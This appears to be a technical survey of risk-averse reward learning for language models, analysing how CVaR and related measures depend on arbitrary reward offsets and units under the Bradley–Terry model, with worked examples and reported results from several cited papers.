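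| Measure, pooled over both prompts | P | Q | P after the shift | Q after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| CVaR or quantile, α = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations | 0.75 | 1 | −1.5 | −2.75 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | 0.64 | 1 | −1.43 | −3.31 |

P leads by 0.5 in expected reward both before and after the shift, because the offset adds the same amount, E[C(x)], to every policy's mean. All the other measures reverse their ranking of the policies. The offset determines which prompts supply the worst outcomes, and after the shift, the worst half of each policy's outcomes comes from the second prompt alone.

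Choosing a different pooled measure doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a measure depends only on the pooled distribution of rewards, and its rankings stay the same whatever constant we add to each prompt's rewards. A policy that earns 0 and 3 on the two prompts has the same distribution as one that earns 3 and 0, so the two tie. If we subtract 5 on the second prompt, the first policy earns 0 and −2 and the second earns 3 and −5, and they must still tie. The same argument with other rewards and offsets shows that moving any amount of reward from one prompt to the other makes no difference, so only the total matters. The measure therefore can't distinguish between two policies that give one fixed response to each prompt and have the same expected reward, however unevenly they spread it across the prompts.

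### Tails pooled over prompts

RA-RLHF, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, takes its tail from a pool of episodes with different prompts, where an episode is a prompt and its continuation. Each training step draws a batch of prompts, generates a continuation for each and scores the results. Early steps update the model on the whole batch so that it also learns from successes. The share of episodes used then falls at a constant rate to the chosen α and stays there, with only the lowest-scoring episodes kept.

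The table gives average scores for GPT-2 on the hardest prompts, where higher is better.

| Task | Untrained GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a film review positively | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Continue a Wikipedia discussion comment without toxicity | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Continue a prompt from RealToxicityPrompts without toxicity | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training slightly reduced fluency. On film reviews, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, rose from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4 with the risk-averse version. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

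Prompt offsets do not undermine these results, because the scores came from sentiment and toxicity classifiers. A classifier scores each text separately, so its scores for different prompts share one scale. That scale also has a meaningful zero. If the score is the log odds of a positive label, zero means that the classifier assigns both labels equal probability.

A reward model trained on comparisons has no such common scale. Suppose its rewards for poems happen to be 5 units lower than its rewards for medical answers. The worst tenth of a batch might then consist entirely of poems, and the language model would get no further training on medical advice. RA-RLHF updates the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with an estimate of the average for that prompt. This removes the offset's effect on the size of an update, but the offset has already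 determined which episodes are used in it.

In practice, the offsets probably vary smoothly from one kind of prompt to another, because a neural network tends to treat similar prompts similarly. However, nothing in the training loss makes them reflect how good the answers to one prompt are compared with the answers to another.

### Tails within each prompt

Liu and colleagues use a different objective in risk-conditioned RLHF. They compute a CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts:

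E_x[CVaR_α(G(x,y))], where G(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

G is the reward minus each response's contribution to the KL penalty. Adding an offset C(x) to the reward raises each prompt's CVaR by C(x) and the average CVaR by E[C(x)] under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The algorithm uses a small network to predict a separate threshold η for each prompt and each α, and the threshold can absorb the offset. RA-RLHF's algorithm ranks the whole batch together, although Liu and colleagues describe its objective as per-prompt too.

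The drawback is that the objective is neutral about risk across prompts. Suppose one model always gives a dangerous answer, with reward −4, to the same 10% of medical questions, and a helpful answer, with reward 2, to the rest. A second model gives the dangerous answer to every question with a probability of 10%, and the helpful answer otherwise. Ignoring the KL term, both have an expected reward of 1.4. At α = 0.1, the average CVaR is 1.4 for the first model and −4 for the second. Penalizing the first model's risk would require knowing that its dangerous answers are worse than its helpful answers to other questions, and comparisons within a prompt do not show this.

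Liu and colleagues trained one small language model, Pythia-70M, at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the values in between. At α = 0.2 on a safety task, its CVaR was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for an RA-RLHF model trained for that α and −2.83 for the untrained model. The single model also nearly matched the specialized ones on film reviews and toxic prompts. When another language model judged the responses, the specialized models won between 49% and 56% of comparisons.

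The specialized models show how much a poor choice of α can reduce reward. On film reviews, the reward was the probability that a classifier assigned to positive sentiment. Over the worst fifth of outcomes, a model trained at α = 0.1 averaged 0.66 and one trained at α = 0.9 averaged 0.29. Over the worst four fifths, the α = 0.9 model did better, averaging 0.89 against 0.79. The standard deviations across runs were about 0.25, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

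The objective has a weakness that has nothing to do with offsets. If a model could represent any policy and training found the best one, α would make no difference. The best policy for ordinary RLHF is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives G(x,y) = β · log Z(x) for every response, so G does not vary within a prompt and its CVaR equals its mean. No other policy has a higher mean of G, and a CVaR never exceeds the mean. The ordinary RLHF policy is therefore also the best one for every α.

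This happens because the KL term rewards a policy for making a bad response rarer than it was under the reference policy. For example, if two responses with rewards 0 and 2 are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1, ordinary RLHF gives the worse response a probability of 12%. Its G is then 0 − log(0.12/0.5) = 1.43, the same as the better response's, so it no longer counts as a bad outcome.

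Liu and colleagues did find that changing α while measuring the same tail altered the model's worst outcomes smoothly. By the argument above, that smoothness must come from limits on the model or its training rather than from the ideal solution. A developer can avoid the problem by taking the CVaR of the reward alone and subtracting the KL penalty separately. In the example with α = 0.5, this lowers the probability of the worse response from 12% to 1.8%.

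Liu and colleagues also say they have not solved how to choose α for a particular use. They know of no generally accepted procedure in any field that uses CVaR, and report that practitioners usually follow regulations or try several values. For high-stakes uses, they recommend restricting users to a range of α that developers have validated.

### Rewards for whole trajectories

*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. It assumes a known link function from reward gaps to choice probabilities, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each trajectory. It also requires the risk measure to depend only on the reward of the whole trajectory, because comparisons of trajectories may not determine how to divide that reward among the steps.

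The published objectives are weighted averages of quantiles, including CVaR. The static version applies the average to the distribution of final rewards. The nested version works backward and applies it at every random step, which is more cautious. If two coin tosses determine the reward and α = 0.5, the static CVaR averages the worst two of the four outcomes, while the nested CVaR takes the worse result at each toss, which gives the worst of the four.

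Both versions give meaningful rankings in this setting. The bounds on the reward do not fix its zero, since rewards that run from 0.2 to 0.7 could all be 0.1 higher. But every trajectory starts from the same state, so there is only one offset, and it does not change a ranking by weighted averages of quantiles. An unknown unit would not change the ranking either. The ranking therefore does not require a known link when outcomes are varied enough to determine an interval scale without it, though Zhao and colleagues rely on the link to estimate the reward.

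### Disagreement between annotators

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the risk comes from how people judge a response, not from which response the model produces. Annotators may disagree because they have different values or follow different instructions. The reward model therefore predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, and a cautious developer can prefer responses whose utility is high even at a low quantile.

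One version predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer response a to response b is

Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)]/√(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every μ and s by the same positive number changes nothing, and neither does adding an offset to every μ for a prompt. The 0.01-quantile of a normal distribution is μ − 2.33s, so it ranks the responses to a prompt the same way after either change.

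The other version predicts probabilities for a set of evenly spaced utility levels. Its loss depends only on how often a draw from one response's distribution lies above a draw from the other's, so any increasing relabeling of the levels fits equally well. Such a relabeling also preserves how responses rank by any given quantile, but it can change how they rank by mean or variance. Siththaranjan and colleagues nevertheless use the variances to measure how much disagreement a dataset contains.

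The reward models were trained on comparisons, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. The version with utility levels did so in 32.1% of cases when responses were scored by the mean and in 13.4% when they were scored by the 0.01-quantile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either method, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

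However, comparisons can leave the quantiles themselves undetermined. Suppose people prefer response A to response B half the time. Everyone might place both at level 2, or everyone might place A at level 2 while half place B at level 1 and half at level 3. Both cases produce the same comparisons, but A's 0.01-quantile is higher than B's only in the second. Comparisons with other responses can help. For example, a response that everyone places between levels 2 and 3 would always beat B in the first case but only half the time in the second. With few comparisons per prompt, the quantiles depend on what the network has generalized from other prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when such hidden differences affect people's choices, no algorithm can always recover even the order of the responses' expected utilities.

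### Rewards defined by the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy π* in reverse:

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. DPO drops it and treats β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the reward. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *KTO* that this implicit reward is the original reward shifted by an amount that depends on the prompt, so C(x) = −β · log Z(x).

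This choice of C(x) is a convention. In the example with rewards of 0 and 2, log Z(x) is 1.43, so the implicit rewards are −1.43 and 0.57. Original rewards of 100 and 102 would give the same implicit rewards. If people like two responses equally, both implicit rewards are zero, whether the responses are excellent or dangerous. The implicit rewards also depend on the reference model. If the reference policy gives the worse response 90% of the time instead of 50%, they become −0.49 and 1.51, although nobody's preferences have changed. A CVaR pooled over implicit rewards would therefore have a definite value, but it would measure performance relative to the reference model.

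KTO, proposed by Ethayarajh and colleagues, learns from single responses that people label desirable or undesirable. It is based on prospect theory, which describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point z₀. The value of a desirable response is proportional to σ(β(r − z₀)), where r is the log of the probability ratio without the factor β, and β is a parameter of the value function. A larger β makes the function flatten sooner, which Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret as more risk aversion in gains and more risk seeking in losses.

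They prove that comparisons do not determine these values if the reference point stays fixed. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and −1, with z₀ = 0 and β = 1. Their values are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the Bradley–Terry prediction at 88% but changes the values to 0.998 and 0.982, so the gap nearly disappears. KTO avoids the ambiguity in two ways. Its reward is a log probability ratio, which has no free offset, and its reference point is the average of that reward over the model's own responses. In practice, KTO estimates one reference point for each small batch of examples.

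In their experiments, replacing the curved value function with a straight line lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 53.5% to 42.0%. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 also lowered it, to 45.0%. These results show that the shape of the curve affects training, but not whether it represents how cautious people are.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ra-DPO, which adds a risk term to the DPO loss. At each token (a word or piece of a word), Ra-DPO applies CVaR or entropic risk to the logarithm of the ratio between the reference model's probability and the new model's, and sums the results. This logarithm has a natural unit and a natural zero, where the two models agree, so even entropic risk is well defined here. However, the term measures the risk of drifting from the reference model, and a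 response can be harmful without any drift if the reference model already gave it often.

On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to a set of instructions, Ra-DPO had a win rate of up to 55.7% after correcting for length, against 44.7% for DPO. Zhang and colleagues also report less drift, with similar or better accuracy in predicting preferences. These results don't measure how bad the worst responses are.

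### Concave transformations of the reward

A simpler approach passes the reward through a concave function before training. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, combine one reward model for helpfulness with another for harmlessness. They transform the harmlessness reward so that very low values count for more and improvements above a threshold τ count for less. With the settings they selected, the function is

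f(r) = log(r + 1) for r > 0, and f(r) = 2r for r ≤ 0.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with this function and compared it with a version trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. A larger model judged the new version less harmful in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%, excluding ties.

The threshold is at zero, and the 1 inside the logarithm is an amount of reward, so the function depends on both where zero is set and the unit of reward. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3, the two options tie, since log 2 is half of log 4. Adding 1 to all rewards or dividing them by 10 makes the function favor the gamble, while subtracting 1 or multiplying by 10 makes it favor the sure reward.

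Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the settings by a grid search on validation data. This can compensate for the overall unit and zero of a particular reward model, but a single threshold cannot correct for offsets that differ between prompts. A harmless answer falls below the threshold when the prompt's offset is low enough, and a harmful answer clears it when the offset is high enough. Other concave functions of the raw reward, such as the logarithm of the logistic function, have the same problem.

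### The worst case over several reward models

Developers sometimes train several reward models and use the lowest score, in case one of them gives a bad response a high reward. This method has the same flaw even within a single prompt, because each model can have its own offset.

Suppose model 1 scores answers A and B at 0 and 1, and model 2 scores them at 2 and 0. Ranked by their lowest scores, A and B tie at 0. If we add 5 to model 2's scores, the lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If we subtract 5 instead, they are −3 and −5, so A wins. In both cases, the ranking depends only on the model with the lower offset. Subtracting the standard deviation between models from their mean has the same problem, because with two models this gives exactly the lower score. The mean ranks A higher by 0.5 in every case.

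Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Helping or Herding?*, where they call the minimum and the median "meaningless" if different reward models choose different values of C(x). They added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to

[r(x,chosen) + r(x,rejected)]²,

which pulls the two rewards in each compared pair toward opposite values. Reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free offset and did not need the penalty.

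The penalty gives all the models a common zero, but its position depends on which responses people compared. If they compared A and B, the scores become −0.5 and 0.5 in model 1, and 1 and −1 in model 2. The lowest scores are −0.5 for A and −1 for B, so A wins. If they instead compared A with a third response, C, which model 1 originally scored at 3 and model 2 at 0, setting the average of A and C to zero gives A and B scores of −1.5 and −0.5 in model 1, and 1 and −1 in model 2. The lowest scores are then −1.5 for A and −1 for B, so B wins, although the gaps between rewards within each model haven't changed.

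Pessimism helped little in the experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues tried several ways of combining sets of five reward models and found only small differences between the methods. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and they judged the minimum worse overall. On a summarization task, they generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest reward. When the reward was the mean of five separately pretrained models, the chosen summaries beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with an average of 85.3% for a single reward model.

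Taking the mean or the minimum of the reward models' scores doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the outputs were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data, because every reward model gave lists higher scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, averaging removes independent errors but leaves any bias the models share.

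### Even risk-neutral RLHF needs a unit

Ordinary RLHF tolerates prompt offsets but not a change of unit, because it weighs the reward against the KL penalty. If all rewards are multiplied by a, the objective becomes

a · E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = a · {E[r] − (β/a) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)}.

Multiplying the rewards by a therefore has the same effect as dividing β by a. KL has no unit, so β must have the same unit as the reward. In the example with rewards of 0 and 2 and β = 1, the better response has a probability of 88%. Doubling the rewards raises this to 98%, and doubling β as well brings it back to 88%. The same holds for risk-conditioned RLHF, where multiplying the rewards by a also multiplies CVaR by a, but multiplies the whole objective by a only if β is multiplied by a too.

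Under the Bradley–Terry convention, setting β = 1 means that if the reference policy gives two responses equally often, the trained policy gives them in the same proportions as annotators prefer them. The trained policy therefore moves further from the reference policy on prompts where annotators are more consistent, even if the stakes are no higher.

A developer can avoid choosing β in units of reward by setting a target for the KL divergence, which determines how far the model may move in total. Chaudhary and colleagues use a controller that raises β by up to 2% per update when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. If someone doubles all the rewards, the controller should end up doubling β, which leaves the policy unchanged.

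Normalizing the rewards also replaces their unit. Dividing them by their standard deviation across a batch removes any overall factor a, but this standard deviation includes differences between prompts and therefore depends on the offsets. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the offsets have a standard deviation of 3. The total standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, so normalization shrinks the gaps within each prompt by a factor of 3.2, which has the same effect as making β 3.2 times larger. If the offsets were equal, normalization would leave the gaps unchanged. Even risk-neutral training therefore depends on the offsets when rewards are normalized this way.

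Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. This cancels both C(x) and a(x), and β becomes a pure number. It also removes differences in severity, since rewards of 0 and 0.1 for one prompt and of 0 and 10 for another both become −1 and 1. If a developer then took the worst tenth of all normalized rewards, the duller of two harmless poems would score as low as a dangerous medical answer.

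## Does the Bradley–Terry scale measure how much outcomes matter?

CVaR treats one response that falls 4 units short as just as bad as two that fall 2 units short. Changing the unit or zero point of the reward preserves this trade-off, so CVaR passes the invariance test, but that doesn't make the trade-off right. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap in reward describes how often people choose one response over another. But a developer who averages rewards needs the gap to measure how much better that response is.

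### Choice frequencies as a measure of intensity

People often confuse options of nearly equal value but rarely choose a much worse one by mistake, so how often they err can reveal the size of the difference in value. Choices without errors would show only which option is better. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this works if many comparisons of each pair all reflect a single set of utilities.

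The idea goes back to Edgeworth, who suggested in 1881 that just noticeable differences provide a common unit of utility, even between people. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) develops this suggestion. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person reliably detects. If "reliably" means 75% of the time, it corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of log 3, or about 1.1. On this view, the unit of a learned reward is meaningful because it depends on how well people can tell outcomes apart. But the view has a consequence that is hard to accept. An editor who notices every comma would have more at stake in the commas than other readers do, because the editor can notice more steps between two drafts.

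The argument also depends on people making errors because two responses are close in value. If they make errors because the difference is hard to see, choice frequencies measure how reliably people can tell the responses apart.

### A spelling mistake and dangerous advice

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements that people would choose nearly every time. One corrects an obvious spelling error in an otherwise identical response, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Because people would choose both equally often, the Bradley–Terry model assigns them the same gap in reward. If people chose the improved response 99% of the time in each case, both gaps would be 4.6 units.

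Comparing the two flawed answers directly would separate their rewards, but the spelling mistake could still count as half as bad as the dangerous advice. Suppose people also prefer an accurate answer with a spelling mistake to a dangerous answer 99% of the time. No reward fits all three frequencies, since two steps of 4.6 would imply that the flawless answer beats the dangerous one 99.99% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit puts the misspelled answer 3.9 units below the flawless one and the dangerous answer 7.8 units below it. If the two flaws occur in answers to different prompts, annotators never compare them.

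Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always select the model a developer would most prefer from data that show only which response is better. Suppose one model is better on prompt 1 and another is better on prompt 2. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their data are then identical, so the algorithm selects the same model for both, and one of them gets the model they prefer less.

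This theorem covers error-free labels, so it doesn't rule out recovering the gaps from frequencies. That is why the spelling example is also needed. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so nobody observes its frequency. A reward model has to infer that frequency from similar pairs.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

To fix this, they ask labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, on responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Some judgments used a reference improvement with a value of 1 instead of money. The labelers reported informally that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than just choosing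 the better response.

The reward model is then trained to minimize the squared error between r(x,better) − r(x,worse) and the stated payment w. Whitfill and Slocum apply the same idea to DPO and call the result CDPO. On held-out judgments, CDPO predicted payments with 55.92% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. Some advantage was to be expected, because ordinary DPO never trained on payments, but the result does show that the payments contain information the DPO model had not recovered from choices.

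They also found that the payments were distributed with a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic, and counted this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This test is weak because the model's logistic distribution describes the noise in choices about a single pair of responses. The payments come from thousands of pairs, and the model does not restrict how far apart in reward the two responses in each pair are.

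The table gives their training results with human data. In the first two rows, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred. The other rows come from training Mistral-7B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it was one of substance or style.

| Result | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the preferred model (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
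| Selected it when the methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favored the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on comparisons that labelers or Claude considered important and worse on those about style, as one would want from a measure of importance, but it didn't get more comparisons right overall. In another experiment, where an existing reward model supplied the exact reward gaps, CDPO achieved 50% higher average reward than DPO. This shows how useful intensities would be if people could report them without error.

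### What a stated payment measures

The method assumes that value is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $100 matters 100 times as much as one worth $1. This is least plausible for the worst outcomes, because a payment can't exceed what a person has. Suppose a labeler has $100 and a logarithmic utility of money, so that paying w dollars lowers their utility by log[100/(100 − w)]. If they would pay up to $50 for one improvement and up to $99 for another, the improvements are worth 0.69 and 4.6 in utility. The second matters 6.6 times as much as the first, although the payment is only about twice as large. Payments would therefore understate differences among the worst outcomes, which are the differences that determine a CVaR.

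Payments are also hard to compare across people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, and justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward by a constant leaves the developer's preferences unchanged. But the theorem applies only when the whole reward is multiplied by the same constant, and here each labeler's payments are divided by a different number. Suppose one labeler sees only medical answers and would pay $100, $200 and $300 for three improvements, while another sees only poems and would pay $1, $2 and $3. After the division, the two sets of payments are identical. Assigning prompts to labelers at random would reduce this problem, but we still couldn't tell whether someone who names larger amounts cares more or is just more willing to spend hypothetical money.

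The labelers did not actually pay, though Whitfill and Slocum cite findings from experimental economics that stated and real payments do not differ greatly. But a labeler who judges medical advice written for someone else will not be harmed if it is wrong, so the stated payment may depend more on how much better an answer looks than on how much harm it prevents. On a small set of shared examples, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

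Even ideal payments would not determine the prompt offset C(x), because each payment concerns two responses to the same prompt. A CVaR pooled over prompts would therefore still depend on these unknown offsets.

### The shape of the scale as a design choice

A developer can decide how much each improvement should count instead of measuring its importance. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ask which increasing transformation of the reward to use, since all of them preserve the ranking of responses. They note that "Bradley-Terry rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities" and derive a transformation from an explicit goal.

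The goal is for the model to sample responses as the reference policy would, given that the response is good. With an exponent that controls the strength of the change, the target is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x,y)^(1/β).

By the earlier formula for the best RLHF policy, training on a reward u reaches this target if u(x,y) = log P(good | x,y). Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, whose reward is r₀(x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives

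u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r₀(x)).

Subtracting r₀(x) cancels the arbitrary offset in each prompt's rewards. The transformed reward is then the logarithm of the predicted frequency with which a response beats the reference response, so it depends on choice frequencies and on the reference response.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. Their raw rewards differ by 2.3, so with β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Training on the raw reward therefore strongly favors an improvement that people would barely notice and that may be an error in the reward model.

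Wang and colleagues trained a small Google model, PaLM-2-XXS, for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference reward for harmlessness was that of a response such as "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness it was the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards of the starting model's own responses. At every distance from the starting model, training on the transformed reward won more comparisons than training on the raw reward, according to two separate judge models. It also produced fewer very low and very high rewards, fewer lists, and fewer stock suggestions to consult a professional. Centering alone made no difference to performance, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed zero made it worse.

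The transformation also changes how rewards for different goals add up. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but with the transformed rewards, training favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities of being good in each respect. This assumes that people judge the two properties independently.

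Later work has transformed the reward with other functions. In the function that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, removing the doubling of the penalty below the threshold sharply reduced helpfulness, because the model began to evade questions, while removing the logarithm above the threshold made little difference. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops Wang and colleagues' logarithm and uses σ(r − r₀) itself, so that the reward stays between 0 and 1 and training remains stable. After one pass through the data, Gemma2-2B had a length-corrected win rate against the starting model of 70.8% with this reward, 47.6% with Wang and colleagues' version and 0.1% with the raw reward.

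These experiments test which reward is easier to optimize without exploiting its flaws, not which one measures harm. The rewards differ most in shape on low-reward outcomes, which a risk-averse objective weights most heavily.

| How often the response beats the reference | Raw reward, centered | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.2 | −9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0.01 |
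| 50% | 0 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

The log-sigmoid flattens the top of the scale but leaves the bottom almost as it was, so it would not separate the spelling mistake from the dangerous advice. The sigmoid flattens both ends, which makes bad and very bad responses almost equal. Suppose half of the worst tenth of policy P's responses beat the reference 0.01% of the time and the other half beat it 50% of the time, while all of policy Q's worst tenth beat it 1% of the time. All three scales rank the individual responses identically, but they rank the policies differently. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the raw reward is about −4.6 for both policies. Q scores higher under the log-sigmoid (−4.6 versus −5.0), and P scores higher under the sigmoid (0.25 versus 0.01).

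### When annotators want different things

When annotators have different values, the frequencies also reflect how many people prefer each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one. If annotators make no errors, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in their individual rankings, so it doesn't measure how strong anyone's preferences are.

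In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% prefer a response without this information, including it lowers the reward by 1.4, however much the grant matters to the other 20%. The learned reward does rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. That condition fails when a response does serious harm to a few people and little to everyone else.

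*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the ranking also depends on how developers collect the data. Suppose two equally common types of people assign three responses the following values.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives shown to people and the other two are equally common, response 2 ranks first. If the share of response 3 rises to 4%, response 1 ranks first, even with unlimited data. When all three responses are equally common, raising the noise level τ from 1 to 2 moves response 2 back above response 1. Noise affects only the unit of the reward for a single annotator, but it can reverse the ranking in a mixed population.

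Borda count can also favor mediocre responses. Shirali and colleagues describe three groups of equal size. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium-length ones. Medium length has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count.

They also prove, under mild conditions, that a weighted sum is the only way to combine different people's rewards that doesn't depend on arbitrary constants. This rules out maximizing the reward of the worst-off group, because which group counts as worst off depends on those constants, as does the lowest score among several reward models. A developer who wants to be cautious about harm to a minority therefore needs more than preference comparisons.

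Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility a developer can lose. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by what a method achieves, in the worst case. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison with noise level τ, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(1/2τ) · (1 + e^(−1/τ))/(1 − e^(−1/τ)).

At τ = 1 this limit is 1.08, so a method can guarantee at most 92% of the best average. At τ = 0.2 it is 2.53, and the guarantee falls to 39%. Choices are more consistent at lower τ, so they contain less information about the intensity of preferences. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no alternative beats on average, reaches this limit with enough data. Ordinary RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially in 1/τ when KL divergence is constrained.

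Knowing who the users are can reduce distortion. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) achieve the same limit for many overlapping groups at once, and their distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favorite response. On people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. All these results depend on the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model is correct for each individual, and therefore that each person's errors measure the intensity of their preferences.

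### When annotators miss what matters

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, questions whether the Bradley–Terry scale measures how much outcomes matter. Annotators have limited time, so they can miss important differences that take effort to detect. They then choose each response about half the time, as they do when two responses are about equally good, and the Bradley–Terry model infers a small reward gap in both cases.

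Xing models the log odds of choosing one response over another as

η + m·Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that people would see after careful thought, m is the attention they give to it, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for longer answers. All three can vary between pairs. If the true difference is 5 but the attention is 0.1, people choose the better response only 62% of the time, and the fitted gap is 0.5.

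If people's attention varies between comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank two outcomes in the wrong order even when the majority chooses the better outcome in every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fit ranks B above A.

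Choice frequencies alone cannot separate the effect of reward from the effects of attention and default tendencies. Any assumed rewards fit the data exactly with suitable values of η. If η is always zero, people are never evenly split, and attention can vary freely between pairs, then any rewards that order each pair as the majority does will fit. The reward scale is then ordinal at best, and CVaR rankings are not meaningful on an ordinal scale. If attention were instead the same for all pairs, with η still zero, the frequencies would determine the reward gaps up to a common factor.

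Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Even if a developer knows how much attention people pay, m, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as 1/m² when m is small. A tenth of the attention therefore requires about 100 times as many labels. Xing suggests recording other evidence, such as response times, or helping annotators notice what they would otherwise miss.

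Some evidence suggests that no single reward fits people's choices. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic (as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no single reward can fit). Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is small, and Xing cautions that mixing different prompts and voters can also cause cycles. The absence of cycles would not show that a reward measures value either, because a uniform preference for concise answers fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

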